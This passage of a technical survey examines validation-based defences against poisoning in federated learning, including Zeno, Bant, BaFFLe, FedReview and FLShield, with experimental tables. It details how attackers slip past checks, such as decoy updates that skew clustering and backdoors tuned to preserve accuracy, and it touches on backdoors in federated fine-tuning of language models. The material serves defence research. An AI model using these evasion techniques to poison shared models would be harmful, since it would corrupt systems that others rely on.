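| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When there were four attackers, underestimating their number by one lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points, while overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 points. A cautious server should therefore guess high. On very skewed data, however, preparing for seven attackers when there are none lowers accuracy by 22 points.

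The limit on κ does not apply to Zeno, because a server with validation examples may be able to tell that an unusual update is useful. Guessing b too low is still dangerous, however. If b is smaller than q, the server accepts more updates than there are honest clients, so at least q − b of them must be Byzantine, however badly they score. Xie and colleagues found Zeno insensitive to b in a test with eight faulty clients, but Molodtsov and colleagues later tested it and reported that its results depended on the number of attackers it was configured for.

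### Two groups of losses

The server may be able to use the validation losses to decide how many updates to reject. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* divides the losses into two groups with 2-means clustering, a standard method. The server starts with the lowest and highest losses as the centres of the groups and assigns every other client to the nearer centre.

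If three honest models have losses of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 and two attackers' models have losses of 2.4 and 2.6, the clustering separates them correctly. But a third attacker can protect the other two by sending a model with a loss of 20. The cluster centres are then 0.50 and 20, and 2.4 and 2.6 are much closer to 0.50, so the server rejects only the decoy. A similar decoy works against FedVal's comparison with the average client, and capping the loss would help here too. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* assumes that malicious clients act independently, so its experiments do not include cooperating attackers.

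The paper's argument for robustness applies directly only to a server that keeps the single best model. That model's validation loss is no higher than that of any honest client's model. If validation loss and true loss never differ by more than δ, the chosen model's true loss is at most 2δ above the average for the honest clients' models. This bound does not follow when the server averages a whole group, because the group may include bad models. In their later paper on FedGreed, Kritharakis and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering method's guarantee requires a known minimum number of honest clients.

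The advantage over older rules also varied. When half of the clients flipped their labels, clustering reached 98.4% on handwritten digits, compared with 49.8% for Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates. The five attackers had flipped their labels in the same way, so their updates resembled each other as much as the honest ones did. On CIFAR-10, the two methods were nearly equal, at 64.9% and 65.1%. Multi-Krum was given the correct number of attackers, which clustering did not need. But the server had 5,000 validation images for CIFAR-10, as many as each client had for training.

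FedGreed keeps the guarantee because it starts from the best model and never accepts a higher validation loss. Its results with a malicious majority depend heavily on how the data is divided. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the rounds after the attack began, with three, five or eight malicious clients out of ten.

| Dataset and attack | Mildly skewed data: 3 / 5 / 8 malicious | Very skewed data: 3 / 5 / 8 malicious |
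|---|---|---|
| MNIST, flipped labels | 97.9 / 97.9 / 96.8 | 95.8 / 94.2 / 67.9 |
| MNIST, random noise | 98.1 / 97.9 / 96.9 | 95.5 / 93.6 / 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | 63.2 / 61.6 / 52.5 | 43.5 / 37.6 / 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 63.4 / 61.6 / 32.8 | 10.2 / 10.1 / 10.2 |

On mildly skewed data, FedGreed withstood eight malicious clients well in three of the four cases. On very skewed CIFAR-10 data, three clients sending random noise reduced the model's accuracy to the level of guessing. Under the same conditions on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, FedGreed reached 19.4% accuracy, while Multi-Krum, which uses no validation data, reached 79.8%.

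Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a client with very skewed data may make almost no progress on the server's examples, so an honest model can have about the same loss as one with added noise. FedGreed's guarantee still holds then, but the best honest model is nearly useless.

### Trust scores

Like FedVal, some other defences weight updates, and they call the weight a trust score. In FLTrust, a 2021 method by Cao and colleagues, the server computes a reference update on its own small, clean dataset. The server rescales the clients' updates and weights each one by how closely its direction matches the reference.

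Molodtsov and colleagues derive trust scores from the same fall in loss that Zeno measures. They call the loss on the server's examples the trial function. In each round, their method Bant computes for client i

θ_i = f̂(x) − f̂(x − γg_i)

where f̂ is now the trial function and g_i is the client's gradient. It sets negative values to zero and divides each result by the total, which gives every client a share s_i. The new trust score combines this share with the previous score:

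new score = (1 − β) · old score + β · s_i

The server then applies the gradients, weighted by these scores, but leaves out every client whose θ_i is zero or negative in the current round.

Suppose three clients start with scores of 1/3, β is 0.5, and their gradients lower the loss by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4. Their shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and their new scores are 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The third client does not contribute in this round, but it keeps half of its earlier score. If it is honest and had an unlucky batch of data, it can return in the next round with some of its influence. An attacker can also build up a score by behaving well for a while, but can use it only for updates that lower the trial loss. The server also has to recognise clients from one round to the next, which Zeno and Zeno++ do not require.

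Bant has no b to set, but its fixed cutoff of zero causes a problem that RONI also has. Bant would ignore the nine honest single-digit clients that scored below zero in the test by Fung and colleagues. If every update raises the trial loss, the model does not change in that round.

A second method, AutoBant, tests combinations instead. It searches for non-negative weights w_1 to w_n that add up to 1 and minimise

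f̂(x − γ(w_1·g_1 + … + w_n·g_n))

Ten single-digit clients could all receive substantial weights here, since the server evaluates their combined effect. The search requires extra model evaluations in every round and tends to leave attackers with small positive weights, which Molodtsov and colleagues blame for some unstable results. Their third method, SimBant, compares the outputs of each client's model on the trial examples with those of a model trained by the server.

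### What Bant's guarantee requires

Molodtsov and colleagues assume only one reliably honest client, which may be the server itself. There may be any number of attackers, and they may know everything the other clients compute. The trial examples can come from the honest client's own data, so the server doesn't need a sample of all clients' data, which Zeno's non-IID theorem requires.

In exchange, the honest clients' data must be similar. The squared difference between any honest client's true gradient and the overall gradient may be at most δ₁ + δ₂‖∇f‖², where δ₂ is no larger than about 1/12. Two terms in the bound on the final error remain after any number of rounds. The first is 3δ₁, so the guarantee weakens as honest clients become more different. The second, a correction missing from Zeno's proof, comes from using N trial examples in place of the full distribution and shrinks roughly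 as 1/N.

Bant's theorem requires a convex trial function, so it does not cover neural networks. The main term of its bound is also n/(βG) times as large as in ordinary training, where G is now the smallest number of honest clients in any round. With ten clients, two of them honest, and β = 0.5, that factor is 10. AutoBant's theorem covers non-convex losses and does not have this factor. If the server finds nearly optimal weights, AutoBant's bound matches that of training with the honest clients alone, apart from the two remaining terms.

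### Hospitals with a malicious majority

Molodtsov and colleagues tested the methods on private heart recordings from five hospitals, each of which acted as one client. The server used 100 trial examples from a public collection. The table gives the final models' F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The F1 score is 1 for a perfect model and low for one that misses many cases or raises many false alarms.

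| Method | No attack | Flipped labels, 3 of 5 malicious | Random gradients, 3 of 5 | Reversed average, 4 of 5 | "A little is enough", 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| AutoBant | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
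| SimBant | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

In the reversed-average attack, malicious clients send the honest average multiplied by −0.5. With four malicious clients and one honest client, the plain mean moves the model backwards at a fifth of the normal speed. Bant and SimBant stayed useful under all four attacks. AutoBant did badly against flipped labels. It raised too many false alarms, though by another measure it still separated sick from healthy patients fairly well.

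Zeno's failure is surprising, since it had worked with 12 faulty clients out of 20 in 2019. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute the failure to Zeno's reliance on the number of attackers, but their main text does not state which b they used. With five clients, b = 2 would leave at least one of three attackers in the average, and b = 4 would leave only one update. The failure may therefore be due to a badly chosen b as much as to a weakness of the score. The comparison still shows a practical advantage of Bant, which used one setting for attacks by two, three and four hospitals.

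Molodtsov and colleagues also trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, using 500 trial images, and a model that ranks search results. Their methods again worked when most clients were malicious, including when seven of ten carried out a reversed-average attack. As in the tests of Zeno, no attacker designed updates to lower the trial loss while doing harm elsewhere.

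## Attacks that leave the validation error unchanged: the BaFFLe defence

Tests of error and loss measure general damage, so they can miss a targeted attack. This is more likely when the affected inputs are rare. Suppose a poisoned update makes the model misclassify 0.5% of ordinary inputs. A random validation set of 100 examples has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. With 1,000 examples, the chance falls to about 0.7%.

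Even if the validation set contains a few affected examples, the test may still miss the poisoned update. The set of 1,000 would contain about five, and misclassifying them would raise the error rate by about half a percentage point. If honest updates sometimes cause changes of that size, a cutoff that accepts those updates will also accept the poisoned one.

The affected inputs can be much rarer than this. Of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, 12 show cars in front of a vertically striped wall, and one standard test attack trains the model to label such cars as birds. Researchers call this attack a semantic backdoor because the feature that triggers it occurs naturally. A random sample of 1,000 images contains none of the 12 about 82% of the time. Other backdoors respond to an artificial trigger, such as a small square of pixels that the attacker adds to an image. A clean validation set of any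 size lacks this trigger, so testing on it can detect the backdoor only through side effects on ordinary predictions. *CrowdGuard* (2022) notes that the model Krum selects may do very well on the test set and still contain an active backdoor.

Tests of loss work better when the targeted error affects a whole class. In experiments by Valadi and colleagues, LFR almost completely blocked an attack that relabelled horses, which made up a tenth of the images, as deer.

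### Targeted poisoning against RONI

RONI had already done badly against spam aimed at a single message. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu and colleagues tested it on other tasks, using ordinary training on one central dataset. Their attacker tries to make the model misclassify one chosen item by adding a few training examples that each have little effect alone but together change the item's classification.

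The attack succeeded in 70% of attempts on CIFAR-10 image recognition, 50% on Android malware detection, 6% on predicting from Twitter posts which software vulnerabilities would lead to attacks, and 34% on predicting which organisations would suffer a data breach. On average, the poisoned models kept at least 97% of their general performance.

The researchers also built a targeted version of RONI, for a defender who already knows of one misclassified item and wants to find the training examples responsible. It tests each suspect example as follows:

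1. It draws several small subsets of the training data, chosen so that a classifier trained on any of them labels the known item correctly.
2. It adds the suspect example to each subset and trains the classifiers again.
3. It rejects the example if the share of classifiers that now mislabel the item exceeds a threshold.

It then repeats the procedure with lower thresholds, so the most harmful examples go first.

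Ordinary RONI corrected none of the successful attacks on the malware and vulnerability tasks. Targeted RONI corrected 15% of those on malware, 40% on vulnerabilities and 20% on data breaches. The malware figures cover only 97 attacks, because RONI often ran out of time on the others. Neither version was practical on images, since each would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks for every threshold. Targeted RONI did best on vulnerabilities, but removing the examples it flagged left the vulnerability predictor with only 67% of its performance.

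Targeted RONI measured the effect of each training example on the attack's target and still missed most of the attacks, because each poisoned example did little harm alone. A server in federated learning would seldom know which item was the target. It would usually find out only when somebody noticed the error, perhaps many rounds after the poisoned updates had entered the global model.

### A server's accuracy check

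Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tested malicious updates against an accuracy check. To check a client's update, the server adds it at full strength to the current global model. It then combines all the other updates into a second model and compares the two models' accuracy on a validation set. The server rejects the update if the first model's accuracy is lower by more than a threshold (ten percentage points in this paper).

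Ten clients trained a neural network on Fashion-MNIST. One of them was malicious and wanted the global model to label a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker. It tried three attacks, and all of them made the global model mislabel the picture. In the simplest, the client pursued only this aim, and its model's accuracy never came within ten points of the global model's, so the check would have caught it in every round. In the second, it also took account of accuracy on ordinary images and of its distance from the honest updates, and it passed the check in 10 of 15 rounds. The third attack balanced these aims better and avoided detection in almost every round.

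A stricter threshold might have caught more of the second attack's updates, but Bhagoji and colleagues warn that it could also reject honest updates, which vary naturally. It would achieve little against a well-balanced attack. The validation set had 10,000 images, so even if it had included the sandal, misclassifying that image would have changed the accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

Krum, which compares updates with one another, did not solve the problem either. It selected the malicious client's update in 26 of 40 rounds.

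The attacker had an important advantage because the data was IID. His own images were a good substitute for the server's validation set, so an update that preserved accuracy on his images would also preserve it on the server's.

### Clients that vote on the combined model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, tried to remove this advantage by testing on the private data of many clients, which the attacker cannot see. The name stands for "Backdoor detection via Feedback-based Federated Learning". In the experiments, a round works like this:

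1. Ten randomly chosen clients train the model, and the server combines their updates into a candidate model.
2. The server sends the candidate to ten randomly chosen validating clients, together with the most recent models it has accepted.
3. Each validating client compares the candidate's errors on its own data with those of the earlier models, and votes to accept or reject it.
4. If at least q clients vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and returns to the previous model. Otherwise it keeps the candidate.

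The server never examines an individual update, so BaFFLe is compatible with secure aggregation. The validating clients send back only a vote.

The clients picked to train in the next round can test the latest model before they start, which saves an exchange of messages. They still have to download the earlier models. In the experiments, a client needed about 20 models of about 10 megabytes each, or 200 megabytes in total. Andreina and colleagues expect compression to reduce this to 20 megabytes. For much larger models, the download could be a serious obstacle on phones.

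### How a client decides

For every class, a validating client calculates the share of its examples that belong to the class but that the model labels wrongly, and the share that the model wrongly assigns to the class. The client then calculates how much each share changed from one accepted model to the next. With ten classes, each change of model gives 20 numbers, which the client treats as a point in 20-dimensional space. It has ℓ such points from earlier rounds and a new one for the candidate.

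To decide whether the new point is unusual, the client calculates its local outlier factor (LOF), a standard measure of how isolated a point is. For a point a with k nearest neighbours,

reach(a, b) = the larger of the distance from a to b and the distance from b to its own k-th nearest neighbour

density(a) = 1 / (average of reach(a, b) over the k nearest neighbours b)

LOF(a) = (average density of those neighbours) / density(a)

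A point surrounded by others has an LOF of about 1, and an isolated point has a higher LOF. For example, suppose each point is just the change in the error on cars instead of 20 numbers, and the changes in the last four rounds were −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. With k = 2, a new change of 0.15 percentage points has an LOF of 1.0, while a change of 1 percentage point has an LOF of 5.7.

The client votes to reject if the candidate's LOF is higher than the average LOF of recent accepted changes. This cutoff adjusts to the normal variation on each client's own data, so nobody has to choose a permissible rise in error. With ℓ = 20, the client uses k = 10 and averages over the last five changes.

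Unlike RONI, this rule can reject an update for a sudden improvement on one class as well as for a sudden decline. It could therefore reject an honest client's update because it improves the model on rare data. Honest updates also cause large changes early in training, so Andreina and colleagues start the defence only once the model has begun to stabilise.

### Side effects of a backdoor

The class-by-class comparison can detect a backdoor because a neural network uses the same parameters for many inputs. To make the model label cars in front of striped walls as birds, an attacker has to change parameters that also affect its predictions for other cars. The model may then label some ordinary cars as birds too.

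In one experiment, each client had about 450 images from CIFAR-10. Suppose a backdoor makes the model mislabel three ordinary cars as birds, while the honest updates in the same round correct three mistakes on other classes. The overall error rate stays the same, but the share of the client's images that are mislabelled cars rises by 0.67 percentage points, and so does the share wrongly labelled as birds. If these shares normally change by 0.1 percentage points, the client will notice.

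However, a large network may be able to learn a rare feature without changing its other predictions, especially if the feature is an artificial trigger that never occurs in ordinary images. An attacker with representative data can also train the model to keep its ordinary predictions, as Bhagoji and colleagues showed. Andreina and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They designed their rule for semantic backdoors and only conjecture that other rules could detect other kinds. They expect attackers to lack representative data because clients' data varies so much.

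### Detection rates

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on moderately non-IID data from CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, and FEMNIST, with 3,550. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor targeted images of cars with a striped background, which none of the validating clients had. On FEMNIST, the model learned to label one whole class as another. Each run started from a model that was already over 90% accurate and lasted 50 rounds, during which a single malicious client attacked three times. The researchers repeated each run five times.

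The table compares ten voting clients with a server that applies the outlier rule to its own data. The voting threshold q is 5. Each range covers three ways of dividing the data between the server and the clients.

| Dataset and number of earlier changes (ℓ) | Honest rounds rejected, server alone | Honest rounds rejected, clients' vote | Poisoned rounds missed, server alone | Poisoned rounds missed, clients' vote |
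|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 16–19% | 1–2% | 0% | 0–10% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 11–19% | 2–3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 30 | 2–17% | 0–2% | 0–40% | 20–60% |
| FEMNIST, 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| FEMNIST, 20 | 0–18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FEMNIST, 30 | 1–22% | 0% | 0% | 0–10% |

With ℓ = 20, the clients detected every attack and rejected at most 3% of honest rounds. When the server voted too, they still detected every attack, and they rejected 3% to 4% of honest rounds on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST.

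The vote greatly reduces false rejections. If each of ten clients independently objected to 20% of honest models, five or more would object to the same honest model only about 3% of the time. On CIFAR-10, any voting threshold from five to seven gave good results. On FEMNIST, every threshold from three to nine worked perfectly, because all the clients detected the attack. That attack changed the labels of an entire class, so it was much easier to detect than a backdoor in the narrow sense.

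The choice of ℓ matters more. BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST with ℓ = 10, and the clients missed up to 60% on CIFAR-10 with ℓ = 30. Andreina and colleagues chose ℓ = 20 after seeing these results. A server that doesn't know what attack to expect could not tune ℓ this way.

The perfect detection rates also come from few attacks, at most 15 per setting. A defence that misses 18% of attacks would still catch 15 in a row about 5% of the time.

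In another experiment, the attacker adjusted his updates until they passed the outlier rule on his own data. The clients and the server together still detected all of them. The clients alone missed 11% under one division of the data and none under the other two, while the server alone missed a third under two of the three divisions. These results support the idea that varied private data makes the test harder to evade, but they depend on the attacker being unable to obtain data similar to that of most clients.

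The researchers also tested attacks made before the defence was running. On CIFAR-10, backdoors planted in rounds 100 and 300 faded within a round because the model was still changing quickly. Once BaFFLe was active, from about round 500, it missed only one attack across the two datasets.

### Malicious voters

Malicious clients can also be among the voters. They can vote to accept a poisoned model or to reject an honest one, a problem that defences in which clients review single updates share. Let n be the number of voters, m the number of malicious ones, and e the share of honest voters who fail to notice a poisoned model. The vote stops the poisoned model if

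(1 − e)(n − m) ≥ q

To keep malicious voters from blocking an honest model by themselves, q must also be larger than m.

In the test with adjusted updates, about half of the honest voters missed the attack in the worst cases. For that miss rate (e = 0.5) and ten voters (n = 10), Andreina and colleagues estimate that BaFFLe can withstand up to three malicious voters. Their estimate requires only that the honest voters who object outnumber the malicious ones. But most of the experiments used a threshold of five objections. With three malicious voters, three or four of the seven honest ones would object, which is too few. Even with one malicious voter, only four or five of the nine honest ones would object, so the threshold might not be reached.

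A lower threshold would catch more poisoned models but make it easier to block honest ones. The voters are also a random sample, so the number of malicious voters varies between rounds. If 30% of a large population of clients are malicious, at least five of the ten voters will be malicious in about 15% of rounds, which is enough to reject any model. The main experiments involved only one malicious client, so they did not test malicious voters acting together.

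### Rejecting a whole round

BaFFLe can detect that a combined model is poisoned, but it cannot identify the client responsible. The server therefore discards the honest updates along with the poisoned one.

The share of honest updates discarded rises quickly with the number of attackers. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and send a poisoned update whenever the server picks them, about two thirds of ten-client rounds will contain at least one poisoned update, so even a perfect detector would leave only a third of the rounds for training. With 20 malicious clients, it would leave about a tenth. LFR would lose far fewer honest updates, but it has to test individual updates, which the server cannot see under secure aggregation.

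An attacker who only wants to stop training can submit an obviously harmful update, which will make the voters reject the round. The malicious client remains in the system and can do the same the next time the server picks it.

### Later tests of BaFFLe

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) tested BaFFLe as a baseline for a new defence. The attackers used artificial triggers on three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and two text datasets (news articles and questions from Yahoo Answers). Up to four of the ten clients were malicious.

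BaFFLe's results were unstable. It detected text attacks better than image attacks, because the image attacks largely preserved accuracy and changed the errors on clean examples less. When 40% of the clients attacked round after round, BaFFLe lowered the attacks' success rate by about 25 percentage points on average, but the rate remained above 45%.

The results also varied between triggers. On Fashion-MNIST with IID data, a small copyright logo worked as a trigger 53% of the time under the plain mean and 7% under BaFFLe. With an Apple logo, the rates were 80% and 48%.

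These tests were harder for BaFFLe than those in the BaFFLe paper. The image models had trained for only ten rounds when the attacks began, so honest updates were probably still causing large changes. Against the repeated attacks, BaFFLe also used ℓ = 10, the setting at which it had missed every attack on FEMNIST. Finally, all ten clients took part in every round, so no round was clean once the attacks began, and perfect detection would have stopped training.

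BaFFLe did much better in a test with 20 clients on the Yahoo questions. The attack's success rate stayed below 10% when 40% of the clients were malicious, compared with 99.7% under the plain mean. But this attack also lowered the undefended model's ordinary accuracy to 10.5%, about the level of guessing among ten topics, and a test on clean examples can detect attacks of that kind. The model's accuracy was four to five points lower under BaFFLe than under the new defence, which the paper attributes partly to the rejection of whole rounds.

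The new defence, like FedGraM, examines how a model represents different inputs instead of counting its errors. The server runs each client's model on 100 clean images or texts per class and measures how much the model's outputs differ for each pair of inputs. It then uses LOF to exclude clients whose pattern of differences is unusual. With 40% malicious clients, this kept the attacks' success rate below 5%. The server needs to see each client's model, so the method, unlike BaFFLe, is incompatible with secure aggregation. It also assumes that most clients are honest.

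### Fine-tuning language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a large language model, training an existing model further on their own text. *FedGraph* (2026) reports that current backdoor attacks remain highly effective in this setting and that existing defences offer limited protection. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that traditional statistical defences fail when clients use LoRA, a common method that saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters.

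Both papers propose looking for patterns in the updates themselves. FedGraph groups the updates by a kind of fingerprint and suppresses those that appear malicious. Safe-FedLLM uses a trained classifier to tell malicious LoRA updates from honest ones. The classifier transfers poorly from one language model to another and may become less reliable as the updates change over a long training run.

A test of loss can miss backdoors in text models, just as it can in image models. If a backdoor responds to a particular phrase, the loss may not change on validation texts without that phrase. BaFFLe's comparison of classes is also hard to apply to a model that writes free text, because its answers do not fall into a fixed set of classes. The clients could sort their examples by subject and compare the loss for each subject, but a harmful answer to a single kind of question could still have too little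 effect on the subject's average loss to be noticed.

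## Clients as reviewers: FedReview and FLShield

LFR, Zeno and FedVal all need labelled examples on the server, and a server often has none that represent the clients' data. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to Zeno and to the rejection rules of Fang and colleagues in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, and they also object to the extra computation. Their defence, SignGuard, instead compares updates with one another. The server counts how many entries of each gradient are positive, negative or zero, and discards gradients with unusual counts.

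The clients do have suitable data, so they could run the test instead. BaFFLe has them vote on the combined model, but rejecting that model discards all of that round's updates. In FedReview and FLShield, clients help the server pick out the bad updates and keep the rest. As in BaFFLe, some reviewers may work for the attacker. Reviewers who see other clients' updates may also learn something about those clients' data.

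### A round of FedReview

Zheng and Li (2024), in *FedReview*, add a review to each round of training:

1. The server picks ten clients at random to train the model, and collects their updates.
2. It picks ten other clients at random as reviewers and sends all ten updates to each of them.
3. Each reviewer adds each update in turn to the current global model and measures the loss on its own training data.
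4. The reviewer ranks the updates by loss, counts those with an unusually high loss, and sends the ranking and the count to the server.
5. The server takes the median of the ten counts as its estimate, n, of the number of poisoned updates.
6. Each reviewer's ranking gives one vote to each of its n worst updates. The server discards the n updates with the most votes and averages the others.

A reviewer treats a loss as unusually high if it exceeds

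median loss + k·σ

Here σ is the square root of the median squared distance from the median loss, and k is normally 1. Suppose eight honest updates have losses of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.55, 0.57, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.66, and two poisoned ones have 3.0 and 3.2. The median is 0.58 and σ is about 0.05, so the cutoff is 0.63. The reviewer counts three suspicious updates: the two poisoned ones and the honest one at 0.66.

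Because the formula uses medians, a decoy update with a very high loss does not help the attacker. If he raises the loss of one poisoned update from 3.2 to 20, the cutoff stays at 0.63. The same decoy could protect his other updates from FedVal or loss-based clustering.

The cutoff is strict, however. By definition, about half of the losses lie within σ of the median. If the losses are spread symmetrically around it, a quarter lie above the cutoff, so the server discards two or three of ten updates even when nobody is attacking. This does little harm with IID data. Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.80% with FedReview and 87.76% with the plain mean. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes, it was 80.45% with FedReview and 81.06% without it.

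### Results against a reversed update

In the main attack, malicious clients send the average update multiplied by −λ. They make up 20 of the 100 clients, so a typical round has eight honest updates and two poisoned ones. The mean is then the honest average multiplied by (8 − 2λ)/10, a factor of 0.2 for λ = 3, zero for λ = 4 and −0.2 for λ = 5. With plain averaging, accuracy on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, fell accordingly from 62.3% to 18.4% to 0.35%. With FedReview, it stayed between 82% and 84%.

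The table gives test accuracy in per cent for λ = 5.

| Defence | Purchase-100 | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.4 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 14.3 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 38.8 |
| Median | 37.6 | 30.2 | 10.1 | 49.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 52.1 | 48.3 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| FedReview | 83.0 | 78.7 | 84.6 | 56.5 |
| Plain mean, no attack | 85.5 | 81.1 | 87.8 | 62.5 |

Like the reversed gradients in the tests of Zeno, this attack is easy to detect by testing loss. Zheng and Li chose it because the stealthier MinMax attack hardly worked in their setting. MinMax did little damage because its distance limit kept λ below about 2 when clients trained for five epochs (passes through their data) per round.

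The FedReview paper also tested an attacker who knows about the defense. He uses some of his own clients as stand-in reviewers and searches for the largest backward step they would accept. Some of these updates got past the real reviewers too, but λ again stayed below 2, because an update needs a low loss on ordinary data to pass. All these attacks were untargeted, and a backdoor would probably be harder for the reviewers to detect.

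### Reviewers with skewed data

A reviewer's data can be as unrepresentative as a server's. Zheng and Li tested this by dividing each class among the clients in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter α gives more uneven shares. On EMNIST, the model trained with FedReview under attack had an accuracy of 2.1%, the same as guessing, for both α = 1 and α = 0.1.

Zheng and Li then had reviewers draw a class-balanced sample from their own data and raised the clients' learning rate from 0.01 to 0.015. Accuracy rose to 72.9% for α = 1 and 60.2% for α = 0.1, compared with 74.8% and 72.2% for the plain mean without an attack. They put the remaining drop in accuracy at 2 to 4 percentage points, but it was 12 points in the most skewed EMNIST test.

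The experiment combined both changes, so it does not show how much the balanced samples contributed. If a reviewer has only three examples of a class, balancing can give them more weight, but it cannot help with a class for which the reviewer has no examples.

### Why FLShield's validators see mixtures

In ordinary federated learning, only the server sees a client's update, but FedReview also shows it to ten other clients. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and reviewers are chosen at random, at least one of the ten reviewers is malicious in about 90% of rounds, so the attacker sees nearly every honest update. The attacker can then try gradient inversion, a search for training images whose gradient matches the update.

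Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, therefore send validators mixtures of several updates, which they call representative models. In one version of the defence, the server builds a mixture around each update u:

mixture = current global model + 0.25·u + 0.75·(weighted average of the other updates)

Each other update's weight depends on its cosine similarity to u, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Updates that point away from u get no weight, and longer updates get less weight.

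Suppose a round has six honest and four malicious updates of equal length. The similarity is 0.6 between two updates of the same kind and 0.2 between an honest and a malicious one. A mixture built around an honest update is then 16% malicious, and one built around a malicious update is 70% malicious. This difference is large enough for a loss test to detect.

The other version sorts the updates into clusters and averages each cluster. This produces fewer mixtures, so Kabir and colleagues recommend it for large systems, but the server has to accept or reject all the clients in a cluster together.

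FLShield tested the privacy of the mixtures by running a gradient inversion attack on gradients computed from 16 CIFAR-10 images. It compared the reconstructions with the originals using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. The closest reconstruction from a single client's gradient scored 0.13, while the closest from a cluster's average scored 0.53. Even when the attacker knew the labels and some of the model's internal statistics, the images reconstructed from mixtures were unrecognisable.

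This protection may not always hide individual updates. A client with very unusual data could end up alone in a cluster, and its "mixture" would then be its own update. In the other version, there are as many mixtures as updates, so a validator that receives every mixture could solve for the individual updates if it could work out the weights.

FLShield also needed mixing for detection, and failed when validators tested single updates. Kabir and colleagues explain that a model trained on one client's data generalises poorly, while a mixture draws on the data of several clients. Testing mixtures makes honest validators' reports more alike, so false reports are easier to spot.

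The server uses the mixtures only for testing. After choosing the best ones, it limits the size of the individual updates on which they were based, then averages those updates. In one backdoor test, the accepted mixtures were 8.6% malicious. Averaging these mixtures directly gave the attacker a 51% success rate, compared with 0.43% when the server averaged the individual updates.

### Scoring a model by its worst class

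Each validator measures a mixture on its own examples of each class:

score for a class = loss of the current global model − loss of the mixture

A positive score means an improvement. The validator uses 10 to 30 examples per class and leaves a class's score blank if it has fewer than 10. The server estimates the missing scores from the other reports, removes reports that look like outliers, and averages the rest for each class. It then ranks the mixtures by their lowest class score and keeps the top half.

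Scoring a mixture by its worst class stops an attacker from offsetting damage to one class with gains on others. Suppose an honest mixture lowers the loss by 0.03 on each of ten classes. An attacker's mixture lowers it by 0.06 on nine classes and raises it by 0.2 on the tenth. The attacker's mixture has the better average, 0.034 against 0.03, but its worst score is −0.2, against 0.03 for the honest one. When attackers relabelled cars as trucks in CIFAR-10, the final model recognised 83.6% of cars if the server used the worst class, and 73.0% if it used the average.

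Kabir and colleagues also had validators measure accuracy instead of loss, again with cars relabelled as trucks. The server accepted 26% of the malicious mixtures, compared with none when validators measured loss, and the model recognised 25% of cars instead of 89%. ERR, which uses error rate, was likewise weaker than LFR, which uses loss.

Scoring by class also makes a validator's own mix of classes matter less. In Kabir and colleagues' one-class-expert split, half of each client's images come from one class and the rest from the others. The average distance between two validators' reports was 0.0126 if they specialised in the same class and 0.0128 if they did not. When each validator instead reported one overall score per mixture, the reports differed visibly between specialities.

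### FLShield's results

The table compares FLShield with FLTrust, which relies on clean data held by the server, and with a hypothetical oracle that removes every malicious update. The data was IID, and 40% of the clients were malicious. All figures are percentages.

| Attack and measure | Plain mean | FLTrust | FLShield, one mixture per update | FLShield, clusters | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
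| Untargeted, CIFAR-10: accuracy | 15.3 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 79.1 |
| Cars relabelled as trucks, CIFAR-10: cars recognised | 50.7 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| Coats relabelled as shirts, Fashion-MNIST: coats recognised | 36.9 | 59.7 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10: attack success (lower is better) | 66.3 | 20.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

FLShield sometimes beat the oracle, probably because it also discarded honest updates that generalised badly. It outperformed other defences only against targeted attacks. Against the untargeted attack, FLTrust and RFA did about as well as FLShield. RFA, a kind of median that needs no validation data, scored 80.4%.

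When attackers relabelled coats as shirts in non-IID Fashion-MNIST data, FLShield stayed close to the oracle under both a one-class-expert and a Dirichlet split. In another non-IID test, on loan records divided by US state, attackers relabelled current loans as charged off, meaning the lender had given up on repayment. The model recognised over 97% of current loans under FLShield and 48% under the plain mean. Against a backdoor on the loan data, only FLShield's version with clusters matched the oracle.

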